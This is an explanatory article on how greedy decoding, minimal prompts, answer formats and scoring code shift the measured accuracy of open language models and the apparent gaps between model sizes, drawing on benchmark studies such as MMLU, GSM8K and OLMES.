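# How Greedy Decoding and Bare Prompts Affect the Measured Accuracy of Open Language Models

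## What are greedy decoding and a bare prompt, and how is accuracy computed from them?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A model is open-weight if its developers publish its trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator words the input (the prompt), which rule they use to turn probabilities into text (the decoding rule), and how they find the answer in that text.

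Many evaluators use greedy decoding and a bare prompt because they are the simplest options. Greedy decoding, often called temperature 0, picks the most probable next token, or word piece, at every step. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A bare prompt contains little beyond the question and a cue such as "Answer:", with no solved examples and no request to reason.

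People use scores produced under such settings to support claims about scale, choose models and judge what a model can do. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested eight open models on character-level tasks with greedy decoding. It concluded that scale helps, because accuracy at counting the characters in a string rose from 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 95.8% for the 27-billion-parameter version, with four solved examples in the prompt. It also concluded that programmers should use ordinary code for two of the harder tasks.

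### One question through the pipeline

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. One problem, which appears in an evaluation log on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is about a yacht carrying 20 cows, 15 foxes and three times as many zebras as foxes. The task is to find how many sheep would bring the total to 100. The yacht has 45 zebras and 80 animals in all, so the answer is 20.

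An evaluation program first puts the problem into a template. The template in the log is plain and consists of the word "Question:", the problem, a line break, and "Answer:". The research lab EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program whose tutorial, *Your First Task*, gives the same template for GSM8K.

The program then splits the prompt into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Token length depends on the text and the model. In the word lists that Larni and colleagues used, English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random letter strings averaged 1.9.

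**Next-token probabilities.** From the token sequence the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With a temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* with logit *z* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that after "Answer:" only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

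| Next token | Logit | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (correct) | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and takes the token with the largest logit. The formula also gives that token a probability approaching 1 as *T* approaches 0. In this example, sampling gives a wrong answer about a third of the time at temperature 1 and about 13% of the time at 0.5, and greedy decoding is never wrong. If the logits of 20 and 80 were swapped, greedy decoding would give 80 every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would still give the correct answer, 20, in about a quarter of the draws.

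The program appends the chosen token to the prompt, runs the model again, and repeats this for each new token. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable text. For example, if the first token has probability 0.6 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.30. A first token at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.9 gives 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this pair because it chooses the 0.6 token first.

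**Stopping rule.** Generation ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, when a chosen string appears, or when the output reaches a length limit. EleutherAI's tutorial stops generation at the first blank line, which works for a one-line answer but cuts off a reply that shows its working over several paragraphs. Larni and colleagues used no stop string, only the end-of-text token and a limit of 2,048 tokens (8,192 with a model's built-in reasoning mode on). *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) allowed 512 tokens for GSM8K.

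Next, a rule extracts the final answer from the output. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, includes two such rules for GSM8K. The strict one accepts only a number after the marker "####", which GSM8K's own solutions use, and the flexible one takes the last number in the text. A model might answer the yacht problem with "There are 45 zebras, so 80 animals are aboard, and 20 sheep bring the total to 100." This reply is correct, but both rules mark it wrong. The strict rule finds no answer in it, and the flexible rule extracts 100.

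The short GSM8K configuration in EleutherAI's tutorial has no step for extracting the final answer. Its exact-match test would compare the output with the dataset's entire worked solution, which almost no reply could match. A usable version needs a processing step between output and score, which EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* calls a filter.

**Score and average.** Each question *i* gets a score *c* of 1 or 0, and accuracy is the mean over all *N* questions:

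$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

One question changes accuracy by about 0.08 percentage points on the full GSM8K test set. It changes accuracy by 0.42 points in Manik and Wang's main comparison, which used 238 questions per condition.

### The same question in four forms

The bare form, with the problem slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
Question: A yacht carries 20 cows, 15 foxes and three times
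as many zebras as foxes. How many sheep bring the total to 100?
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples in front. They can show the answer alone, as here, or the working as well:

```
Question: Ann buys 3 bags of 4 apples. How many apples is that?
Answer: 12

Question: [the yacht problem]
Answer:
```

A prompt can also request chain-of-thought, written reasoning that the model produces before its final answer:

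```
Question: [the yacht problem]
Let's think step by step.
```

The fourth form, a chat template, can wrap any of the other three. It adds one special marker to open the user's turn, another to close it, and a third to open the assistant's turn, where the model's output begins. The markers differ between model families.

Public evaluation tools have no shared standard prompt form. *GSM8K* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation library, includes ten solved examples in the prompt by default. EvalScope, another evaluation tool, has a GSM8K template with instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

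You also can't tell what a prompt contains from its name. Manik and Wang's "zero-shot" template is just the question and "Answer:", but their program then appends formatting rules, and the first rule for GSM8K is to reason in at most four short steps. Their chain-of-thought prompt for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, instead ends by forbidding any explanation. They acknowledge this and ran a separate test on ARC-Challenge that allowed a short rationale.

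A bare prompt does not ask for reasoning, but many models reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, therefore separate two kinds of direct answer. In the requested baseline, they ask for the answer alone, but the model can still produce more. In the forced baseline, they write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stop the output after at most 16 further tokens. On one competition problem, one model's reply was 12 tokens long under the forced baseline, 84 under the requested baseline and 218 with chain-of-thought.

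The effect of a bare prompt also depends on the kind of model. Developers train a base model only to continue text. After "Answer:" it is likely to write a number, and it may well then write another "Question:", which is one reason for the stopping rule. Solved examples help a base model because they give it a pattern to continue. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and replies, usually inside a chat template.

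*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, with a prompt that asks only for an option number. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-Nemo averaged 63% over six four-option benchmarks, while the base version averaged 24%, about what guessing gives. The base version and five other models scored almost the same as each other on every benchmark, as they would if they all output the same option every time, so the 24% is poor evidence of how much the base model knows.

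The chat template is easy to forget when evaluating instruction-tuned models. According to EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, the LM Evaluation Harness applies a template only if the user turns it on. The program prints a warning when the model's name or settings contain "inst" or "chat", but Qwen3-8B, which Manik and Wang ran with its template, has neither in its name.

### Scoring by text or by probability

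Everything so far assumes that the model generates text. Multiple-choice questions allow another method, in which the evaluator never decodes anything. The program attaches each option to the prompt in turn, reads off the probabilities of the option's tokens, and adds up their logarithms:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Many evaluators divide the sum by the number of tokens *k* so that long options are not penalized for their length. The model generates no text on these tasks, so greedy decoding and sampling give the same result, and the LM Evaluation Harness ignores settings such as temperature. Greedy decoding can therefore affect only scores computed from generated text.

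The two methods can score the same model differently on the same question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates this with MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. The test's original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. A model got the point if the correct letter was the most probable of the four, even if an unrelated word (the post's example is "Zygote") was more probable than all of them. A method that scores generated text would mark the same model wrong, because its output would be "Zygote".

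The post's figures, from 2023, show that the choice of scoring code can change the measured gap between larger and smaller models. With the original code, LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% and LLaMA-7B 35.1%. The version of EleutherAI's code then in use compared the probabilities of the full option texts instead, and gave 48.8% and 34.2%. The gap between the two models fell from 28.5 points to 14.6, almost entirely because the larger model's score dropped, though neither model had changed. EleutherAI has since revised its code to match the original.

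Changing the code has not solved the problem. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups, 24 of which scored generated text and two of which compared option probabilities. In the reference setup, which scored generated text, Llama 3.3 70B led Mixtral 8x7B by 83.2% to 62.9% (both models predate 2025). Under one probability setup both scored 61%, with Llama ahead by one question, and under the other Mixtral led by three questions. The probability setups also leave the list of options out of the prompt, so the scoring method is not the only difference. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, ranged from 31% to 89% across the 26 setups.

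### Why evaluators keep these settings

Greedy decoding and short, uniform prompts remain common in current work, though few studies use a strictly bare prompt throughout:

| Study | Models | Decoding | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunardi and colleagues, September 2025 | 34, all but one open | Most probable token | No examples; asks for the option number only |
| Manik and Wang, 2026 | 7 open | Temperature 0 | Three minimal templates plus format rules |
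| Parupudi, August 2026 | 12 open, 3 to 70 billion parameters | Temperature 0 | No examples; short cue for a letter or digit |
| Larni and colleagues, October 2026 | 8 open, 2 to 32 billion parameters | Temperature 0 | Zero, one or four examples; fixed reply format |
| Ariel and colleagues, November 2026 | 29 open, up to 35 billion parameters, plus larger ones | Greedy | Answer alone, or step by step |

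One reason for using these settings is that they take less compute. A greedy evaluation needs one run per question, which is also the default in EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, whereas an evaluator who samples will usually want several runs to average out random variation. Short answers save more compute. The 218-token reply quoted above is about 18 times as long as the 12-token one, and Parupudi capped generated answers at 8 tokens.

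Evaluators also choose greedy decoding for reproducibility. Larni and colleagues give this as their reason for using temperature 0, and Lunardi and colleagues say that taking the most probable token avoids randomness. Parupudi adds that without random sampling, a changed score cannot come from a different draw. This is true, but greedy runs can still differ for numerical reasons. Greedy decoding is also conventional. Parupudi notes that static leaderboards score models using greedy decoding without examples, and users who override the LM Evaluation Harness's generation settings must explicitly turn on sampling if they want it.

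The third reason is equal treatment. Manik and Wang kept their prompts minimal and uniform so that tailored wording would not favor any benchmark or model family, and they state that the templates are not optimal for any of them. Lunardi and colleagues also wanted to avoid prompt engineering, but acknowledged that their setup limits structured reasoning. To test the effect of that limit, they had models produce five chains of reasoning per question and took a majority vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and only some of the models could follow the procedure reliably.

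That check covered multiple-choice questions and mostly older models, and its result does not carry over to arithmetic. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found that the one-third of their models with the most to gain from chain-of-thought improved by an average of 69 points over the requested baseline. An evaluator who gives all of those models the same answer-only prompt treats them equally but does not measure most of what some of them can do.

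## How can identical settings favour one model size over another?

Using the same prompt and scoring rule for every model ensures that differences between tests don't cause the accuracy gap between model sizes, but the models may still react differently to the same test. If a prompt lowers every model's score by 5 points, the larger model's lead stays the same. If it lowers the smaller model's score by 20 points and doesn't affect the larger one's, the lead grows by 20 points, and an evaluator can't tell why from the scores alone.

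Detecting this takes a second setting. Write *L* for the larger model's accuracy, *S* for the smaller model's, and A and B for the two settings. The setting-by-size interaction is

$$I = (L_A - S_A) - (L_B - S_B)$$

Rearranged, this is $(L_A - L_B) - (S_A - S_B)$, the number of points the larger model gains from a switch from B to A minus the number the smaller model gains. It is zero when the switch changes both models' scores equally. An evaluator who runs both models only under setting A learns $L_A - S_A$, so using identical settings neither removes the interaction nor gives an estimate of it. The formula applies to any setting, including greedy decoding, but some of the best-documented cases come from multiple-choice tests.

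### Even and uneven errors

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out when a flawed measuring method can mislead a comparison. They compared small models with quantized copies of themselves, which store each parameter in fewer bits, but their algebra holds for any two models. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *π* of the questions. The scoring method awards a point with probability *s* when the model knows the answer and with probability *g* when it doesn't. Measured accuracy is then

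$$m = s\pi + g(1-\pi)$$

If *s* and *g* are the same for both models, the measured gap is $(s-g)(\pi_L-\pi_S)$. For any method better than chance, *s* − *g* lies between 0 and 1, so an error that affects both models equally can shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one.

An error that affects one model more than the other can widen the measured gap between them or reverse it. Suppose the larger model can answer 80% of the questions without guessing, the smaller one can answer 60%, and each guesses the rest from four options, with a 25% chance of being right. If *s* is 0.95 for both, they score 81% and 67%, so the true gap of 20 points appears as 14. If the smaller model can't handle the answer format and guesses on every question, it scores 25% and the gap grows to 56 points. If only the larger model fails this way, it trails by 42 points.

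Abbas and colleagues found a reversal like this when they gave SmolLM2-1.7B and its 4-bit copy 2,000 questions that ask for a choice between a correct answer and an invented one. The copy scored 9.8 points higher than the original when they compared the average log-probabilities of the answer texts, but 13.6 points lower when they had the models pick a letter. The models and questions were the same in both tests, so which model appeared more accurate depended on the scoring method.

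A nonzero interaction in percentage points needs careful interpretation, because points are harder to gain near 100%. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, therefore compare accuracies as log odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). On that scale, a prompt that lifts one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93% helps both about equally. In percentage points, it seems to help the first model about three times as much.

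### The MMLU case of 2023

In 2023 the LLaMA models scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in their developers' own paper, although both reported MMLU. Hugging Face traced the difference to the evaluation code and ran three versions of it on the same models: the original code by the benchmark's authors at UC Berkeley, the code in Stanford's evaluation suite HELM, and EleutherAI's code as of January 2023. All three put five solved examples before each question. Their prompts differ slightly:

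| | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening line | Names the subject | Names the subject | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| After the options | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |

The scoring rules differ more. The original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM's code lets the model generate its answer and checks whether the text is the correct letter, so that letter has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. EleutherAI's code added up the log-probabilities of every token in each option, including the letter and the text, and chose the option with the highest total. In one question about the 2008 financial crisis, option A was a 12-word statement, so the letter was only one of more than ten tokens in the total.

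| Model | HELM | EleutherAI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | −14.9 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | −12.6 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | −4.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1% | 37.7% | −9.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9% | 34.2% | +0.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8% | 35.0% | +7.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | +7.7 |

The gap between LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-7B was 29.8 points with HELM's code and 14.6 with EleutherAI's, a difference of 15.2 points. The gap also halves in log odds, from 1.23 to 0.61, so the percentage scale isn't responsible. The order of the models changed too, with LLaMA-65B leading Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM's code and trailing it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's.

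HELM's code and the original code gave nearly the same scores, within 2.4 points for every model. After five solved examples, these models apparently seldom preferred some other token to a letter. The scores depended more on whether the code scored the letter alone or the letter plus its answer text, probably because the letter was only one term in a long sum in EleutherAI's version. A model with a clear preference for the right letter could lose that advantage to differences in how probable the four texts were. A model with no useful preference among the letters could do better under this method, because the texts gave it some signal.

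Parameter count doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-NeoX-20B has more parameters than LLaMA-13B, yet with letters it did no better than guessing, and it gained the most from the change.

Using the same method for every model doesn't guarantee that they are all tested on the same task. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang tried to run all major models on the same prompts with the same five examples. Claude 3, a closed model, replied in full sentences where the scoring rule expected a letter, so they had to add an instruction to answer with only a letter. Without that instruction, Claude 3 would have lost points for the format of its answers, even when they were correct.

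### Picking a letter or scoring each text

Evaluators usually put a multiple-choice question to a base model in one of two forms. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, define both. In the letter form, the model sees all the options and the evaluator scores its choice of label:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
 A. copper
 B. mercury
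 C. tin
 D. zinc
Answer:
```

In the cloze form, the model never sees the options side by side:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
Answer:
```

The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to "copper", "mercury", "tin" and "zinc" as continuations, which is close to a base model's training task. The letter form requires more of the model, which has to compare the options, choose one, and match it to its label.

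The cloze form has weaknesses of its own. It can't handle an option such as "none of the above", since the model doesn't see what is above. It also favors short and common phrases. Dividing by length deals with the first bias. For the second, evaluators can subtract the log-probability that the model gives the same text without the question:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log P(a \mid \text{question}) - \log P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})$$

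This keeps "bathtub" from beating "whirlpool bath" merely because it is more common. EleutherAI's old MMLU code mixed the two forms, listing the options as in the letter form but scoring their texts as in the cloze form.

Gu and colleagues tested both forms, with five solved examples in each prompt, on 15 base models from 2024 or earlier that ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the models scored between 24% and 28% in the letter form, about what guessing gives. They scored between 31% and 50% in the cloze form, so they had some relevant knowledge that the letter form didn't measure. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, scored 93.7% in the letter form and only 69.0% in the cloze form.

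Their scores for pairs of models from the same family show that the letter form can distort a size gap in either direction:

| Larger and smaller model | Gap, letter form | Gap, cloze form | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 6.7B and 1B | 2.5 | 13.2 | −10.7 |
| OLMo 7B and 1B | 1.9 | 7.8 | −5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B and 7B | 14.7 | 2.0 | +12.7 |
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | 14.4 | 11.9 | +2.5 |

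Neither Pythia model could use letters, so both scored near 25% and a real difference between them almost vanished. In the Llama 2 pair, the skill was still developing. Letters added 11 points to the 13B model's score and took nearly 2 from the 7B model's, widening the gap from about 23 questions with cloze scoring to about 170. Both Llama 3 models handled letters well and gained more than 20 points each, so the gap between them barely changed. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether both models, one of them, or neither can use a format, not just on whether small models struggle with it.

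Training matters as well as size. StableLM2-1.6B beat Falcon-7B by 23 points in the letter format but trailed it by 2 in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues also tracked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B-0424 through training. Its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze scores.

To deal with this, OLMES runs both forms for every model and task and reports the better score. For the Llama 2 pair on ARC-Challenge, it reports the letter score for the 13B model (67.3%) and the cloze score for the 7B model (54.2%), a gap of 13.1 points. Using each model's best score is a reasonable idea of fairness, but the two scores then come from different tests. Strong models could not score as high on the cloze form, so part of the gap may come from using that form for the 7B model.

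Model developers have since adopted this distinction. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, used the cloze form for experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model because it is more informative at that size. For their finished models, they used the better form on most tasks but kept to letters on MMLU, where all the models compared did better with them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two sets of tests, an easy one for decisions based on small training runs and a main one for the final run. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and generated answers for instruction-tuned ones.

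### What newer models show

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence on how the best question form changes with scale in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. They scored saved copies of 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three open-source models with 7 to 9 billion, taken at several points in training. They judged each evaluation setup by whether its scores rose as training went on, stood clear of chance, and ranked the models consistently from one saved copy to the next. When they compared setups that differed only in question form, cloze won 76% of its comparisons for the 2-billion-parameter models and 61% for the larger ones, while the letter form rose from 20% to 38%. They call the change suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

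Qian and colleagues also report that six Norwegian models of equal size, trained on different text collections, ranked in largely reverse order under two setups. A developer choosing training data by these rankings would have picked a different collection under each setup. The setups differed in several ways besides the question form, so the form alone may not explain the reversal.

The most detailed recent figures come from early 2026. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. Without solved examples, the average differences between the forms were large and went both ways:

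| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Letter minus cloze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

The benchmarks that favour letters consist mostly of questions, which often make little sense without the options, such as "Which of the following is ...?" Those that favour cloze contain texts to be continued. HellaSwag, for example, gives the start of a short scene and four possible endings.

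Their scores for individual models show that the gap between sizes depends on the answer format. On MMLU without examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model led the 0.6-billion one by 28.1 points with letters and 9.8 with cloze. The smaller model still scored 51% with letters, whereas the 1-billion models that Gu and colleagues tested had scored about 26% in that format, even with five examples. The older finding that very small base models can't use letters therefore no longer holds in general.

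On HellaSwag with letter answers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 29.2%, 28 points below the 4-billion-parameter model's 57.1%. With cloze, the larger model led by 5 points. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised its letter score to 84.5%, 6.5 points ahead of the smaller model. The same change raised the score of the largest base model in the study, with 24 billion parameters, from 25.2% to 74.6%. A bare prompt can therefore lower large models' scores more than small models' scores, and someone who saw only the results from prompts without examples might mistake this for inverse scaling.

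The cloze scores are also suspect. Lee and colleagues put "Question:" and "Answer:" around each question in the letter form, but in the cloze form they gave no cue that an answer should follow. On CommonsenseQA, one example raised the 14-billion model's cloze score from 30.7% to 70.6% but barely changed its letter score. On MMLU, the interaction between form and size for the 14-billion and 0.6-billion models shrank from 18 points without examples to 10 with one and 8 with five, while the gap between the two models in the letter form stayed at 28 points. More than half of the original interaction thus came from the bare cloze prompt lowering the larger model's score.

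Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the form for each question. When they trained it on a model's own successes and failures, average accuracy was 5.7 to 7.4 points higher than with the better single form on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, and 1.2 points lower on MMLU. Hand-written rules for the same choice mostly lowered accuracy, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA.

They conclude that fixed formats often underestimate models, but by their own description, the input to the classifier behind this evidence includes the index of the answer. If a model picks A every time, a classifier that knows the correct answer can choose the letter form whenever A is right and cloze for the other questions, which raises accuracy although the model has shown no new knowledge. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 49.8% with letters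 and 52.5% with cloze, both close to chance, but 81.2% with the classifier. A leak of this kind would explain the jump better than hidden ability does. The scores for each form alone don't involve the classifier, so the size gaps above are unaffected.

### Is failing to use letters a lack of capability?

One could object that this excuses weak models, since matching an answer to its letter is a useful skill and a low score correctly reflects its absence. Hugging Face raised a related worry in 2023, that comparing only the four letters may help less powerful models too much by ruling out every other reply.

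Hu and Frank take the opposing view, drawing on research on children. A child may know something and still fail a test of it because the instructions are hard to follow. Psychologists call such side requirements task demands. Hu and Frank think an evaluation with fewer task demands measures the intended ability more directly and isn't necessarily more lenient.

To test whether these demands affect small models more, they evaluated 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. They used a more demanding and a less demanding method in each of four areas. For grammar, the more demanding method showed the model two sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was more correct. The less demanding method checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. In three of the four areas, the difference between the methods' results was significantly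 smaller for larger models. The exception was a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. In the Pythia family, the difference hardly changed with size.

These results support the view that knowing an answer and giving it in the required format are separate abilities, and that small models often lose more accuracy to formatting failures. Which ability an evaluator should measure depends on the claim being made. Suppose a company wants a model to sort support tickets by replying with a letter that another program reads. A model that knows the right category but can't produce its letter is useless for this job. The letter score is therefore the relevant one, and the objection is right about claims of this kind.

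Identical settings don't justify claims about how much more one model knows than another. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat the 7-billion one by 14.7 points on science questions with lettered answers, but by only 2.0 points under cloze scoring, which doesn't require letters. The 14.7-point gap therefore doesn't show that the larger model knows much more science. The cloze gap doesn't measure the difference in knowledge either. Llama 3 70B picked the right letter on 94% of the same questions, so it must have known many of the answers that cloze scoring marked wrong, and the 13-billion Llama 2 may have lost points in the same way. These results show that the 13-billion model was better at answering lettered science questions, but not how much more science it knew.

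Solved examples help to show whether a model lacks a skill or only a cue to use it. One example raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 29% to 84% on HellaSwag, so it could plainly answer by letter, and the 29% is a poor measure of its capability even under the objection's own definition. The objection applies better to the eight models that stayed near chance on ARC-Challenge after five examples. They did lack the skill of answering by letter, though their cloze scores show that they knew some of the science.

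## Does greedy decoding score higher or lower than sampling?

Greedy decoding usually scores higher than a single sampled answer does on average. In tests from 2024, the difference ranged from almost nothing on multiple-choice questions to 27 points on programming problems. Many newer models score about the same either way, but a few still lose 9 points or more when an evaluator samples at temperature 1.

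### One-token answers

As in the yacht example, greedy decoding scores either 1 or 0 on a question with a one-token answer, such as an option letter, while the average score under sampling equals the probability of the correct token.

Suppose a model gives four answer letters the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the 0.4 letter is correct, greedy decoding scores 1 and sampling averages 0.4. If the 0.3 letter is correct, greedy decoding scores 0 and sampling averages 0.3. Averaged over one question of each kind, greedy decoding gets 50% and sampling 35%.

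For a whole benchmark, let *a* be the share of questions on which the model's most probable letter is correct, and *p* the probability it gives that letter. Assume that *p* is the same on every question and that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other *k* − 1 letters. Greedy accuracy is then *a*, and sampling averages

$$ap + \frac{(1-a)(1-p)}{k-1}$$

Subtracting this from *a* gives the advantage of greedy decoding:

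$$\text{greedy} - \text{sampling} = (1-p)\,\frac{ak-1}{k-1}$$

This is positive whenever *a* is above 1/*k*, so greedy decoding scores higher if the model's first choice is right more often than a random guess. If the first choice is right exactly as often as a guess, the two methods score the same overall, even though the scores on single questions differ a lot. Sampling scores higher only if the first choice is right less often than a guess, which can happen on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

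Because of the factor 1 − *p*, an unsure model loses more from sampling than a confident one. For example, on four-option questions, a small model with *a* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.7 scores 60% with greedy decoding and 46% with sampling. A large model with *a* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.95 scores 90% and 86%, so sampling widens the gap between the two models from 30 points to 40. Real models are often more confident when they are right, which makes the loss from sampling smaller than the formula implies.

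### Longer answers

A worked solution involves hundreds of token choices, and many different texts end in the same final answer. Greedy decoding produces only one of these texts, and its answer may not be the one the model gives most often when sampled. Suppose a model can open its solution in four ways. One opening has probability 0.4 and always leads to a wrong answer, while the other three have probability 0.2 each and always lead to the right one. Greedy decoding picks the first opening and is wrong every time, though 60% of samples are right. If the first opening led to the right answer and the others to the same wrong one, greedy decoding would be right every time and sampling only 40% of the time.

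Long answers also give sampling more chances to go wrong, because each draw may pick an improbable token that spoils the rest. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports median reply lengths of 212 tokens on GSM8K and 398 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test that needs more reasoning. If one token in 1,000 were bad in this way, a rate chosen only for illustration, 19% of 212-token replies and 33% of 398-token replies would contain at least one, though a model can sometimes recover from it. Greedy decoding avoids improbable tokens, but the most probable token can also be a mistake.

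### The 2024 comparison

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024; final version published at NAACL 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven benchmarks. It tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. For each question, the models generated one greedy answer and 16 to 128 samples at temperature 1.0, without excluding improbable tokens.

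| Benchmark | What the model produces | Samples per question | Greedy minus sampling, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | A program that must pass tests | 128 | +5.5 to +26.7 |
| GSM8K | Working and a number | 128 | +0.7 to +11.5 |
| WildBench (three models) | Replies to hard user requests | 16 | +1.5 to +8.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Replies to technical requests | 16 | −0.1 to +7.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | Reasoning and an option | 32 | −2.9 to +2.7 |
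| MixEval | Short answers | 16 | −0.2 to +2.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Replies to simpler requests | 16 | −2.4 to +2.4 |

On GSM8K and HumanEval, every model scored higher with greedy decoding. On AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply, six of the seven models scored higher with sampling. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because AlpacaEval 2's requests are easier and half of them ask for information, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard's concern code. Llama-3-8B also scored higher with sampling on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU (50.7% versus 47.8%). Song and colleagues do not explain this result.

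The decoding method changed several rankings. On three benchmarks, Qwen2-7B beat another model with greedy decoding but lost to it with sampling. On Arena-Hard, it scored 23.7% against Llama-3-8B's 23.5% with greedy decoding, and 16.1% against 18.4% with sampling. On GSM8K, it scored 83.5% against Yi-1.5-9B's 82.9% with greedy decoding, and 72.0% against 81.0% with sampling. On HumanEval, it scored 67.7% against the much larger Yi-1.5-34B's 64.6% with greedy decoding, and 48.2% against 49.3% with sampling.

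They also describe a GSM8K question that Qwen2-7B got right with greedy decoding and wrong in 89% of 128 samples. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost is more than $10 per class attended. The question is how many classes he can miss. At $10 each, $60 pays for six classes, so he can miss four.

The greedy solution divided $60 by 10 classes to get $6 per class. It then subtracted that 6 from the 10 classes and answered 4, which is correct only because the two sixes happen to match. The greedy reasoning was therefore wrong too, although Song and colleagues present the case as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning. The model scored a full point on this question with greedy decoding and about 0.11 with sampling, and the lower score better reflects how well it understood the problem. The four wrong samples printed in the paper all give different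 answers, so 4 may still have been the most common answer among the samples.

### Qwen2 at three sizes

Song and colleagues ran the same comparison on three sizes of Qwen2:

| | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7% | 14.3% | 28.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.1% | 36.5% | 40.9% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
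| Gap, 7B and 1.5B | 20.4 | 35.5 | 26.8 | 25.6 |
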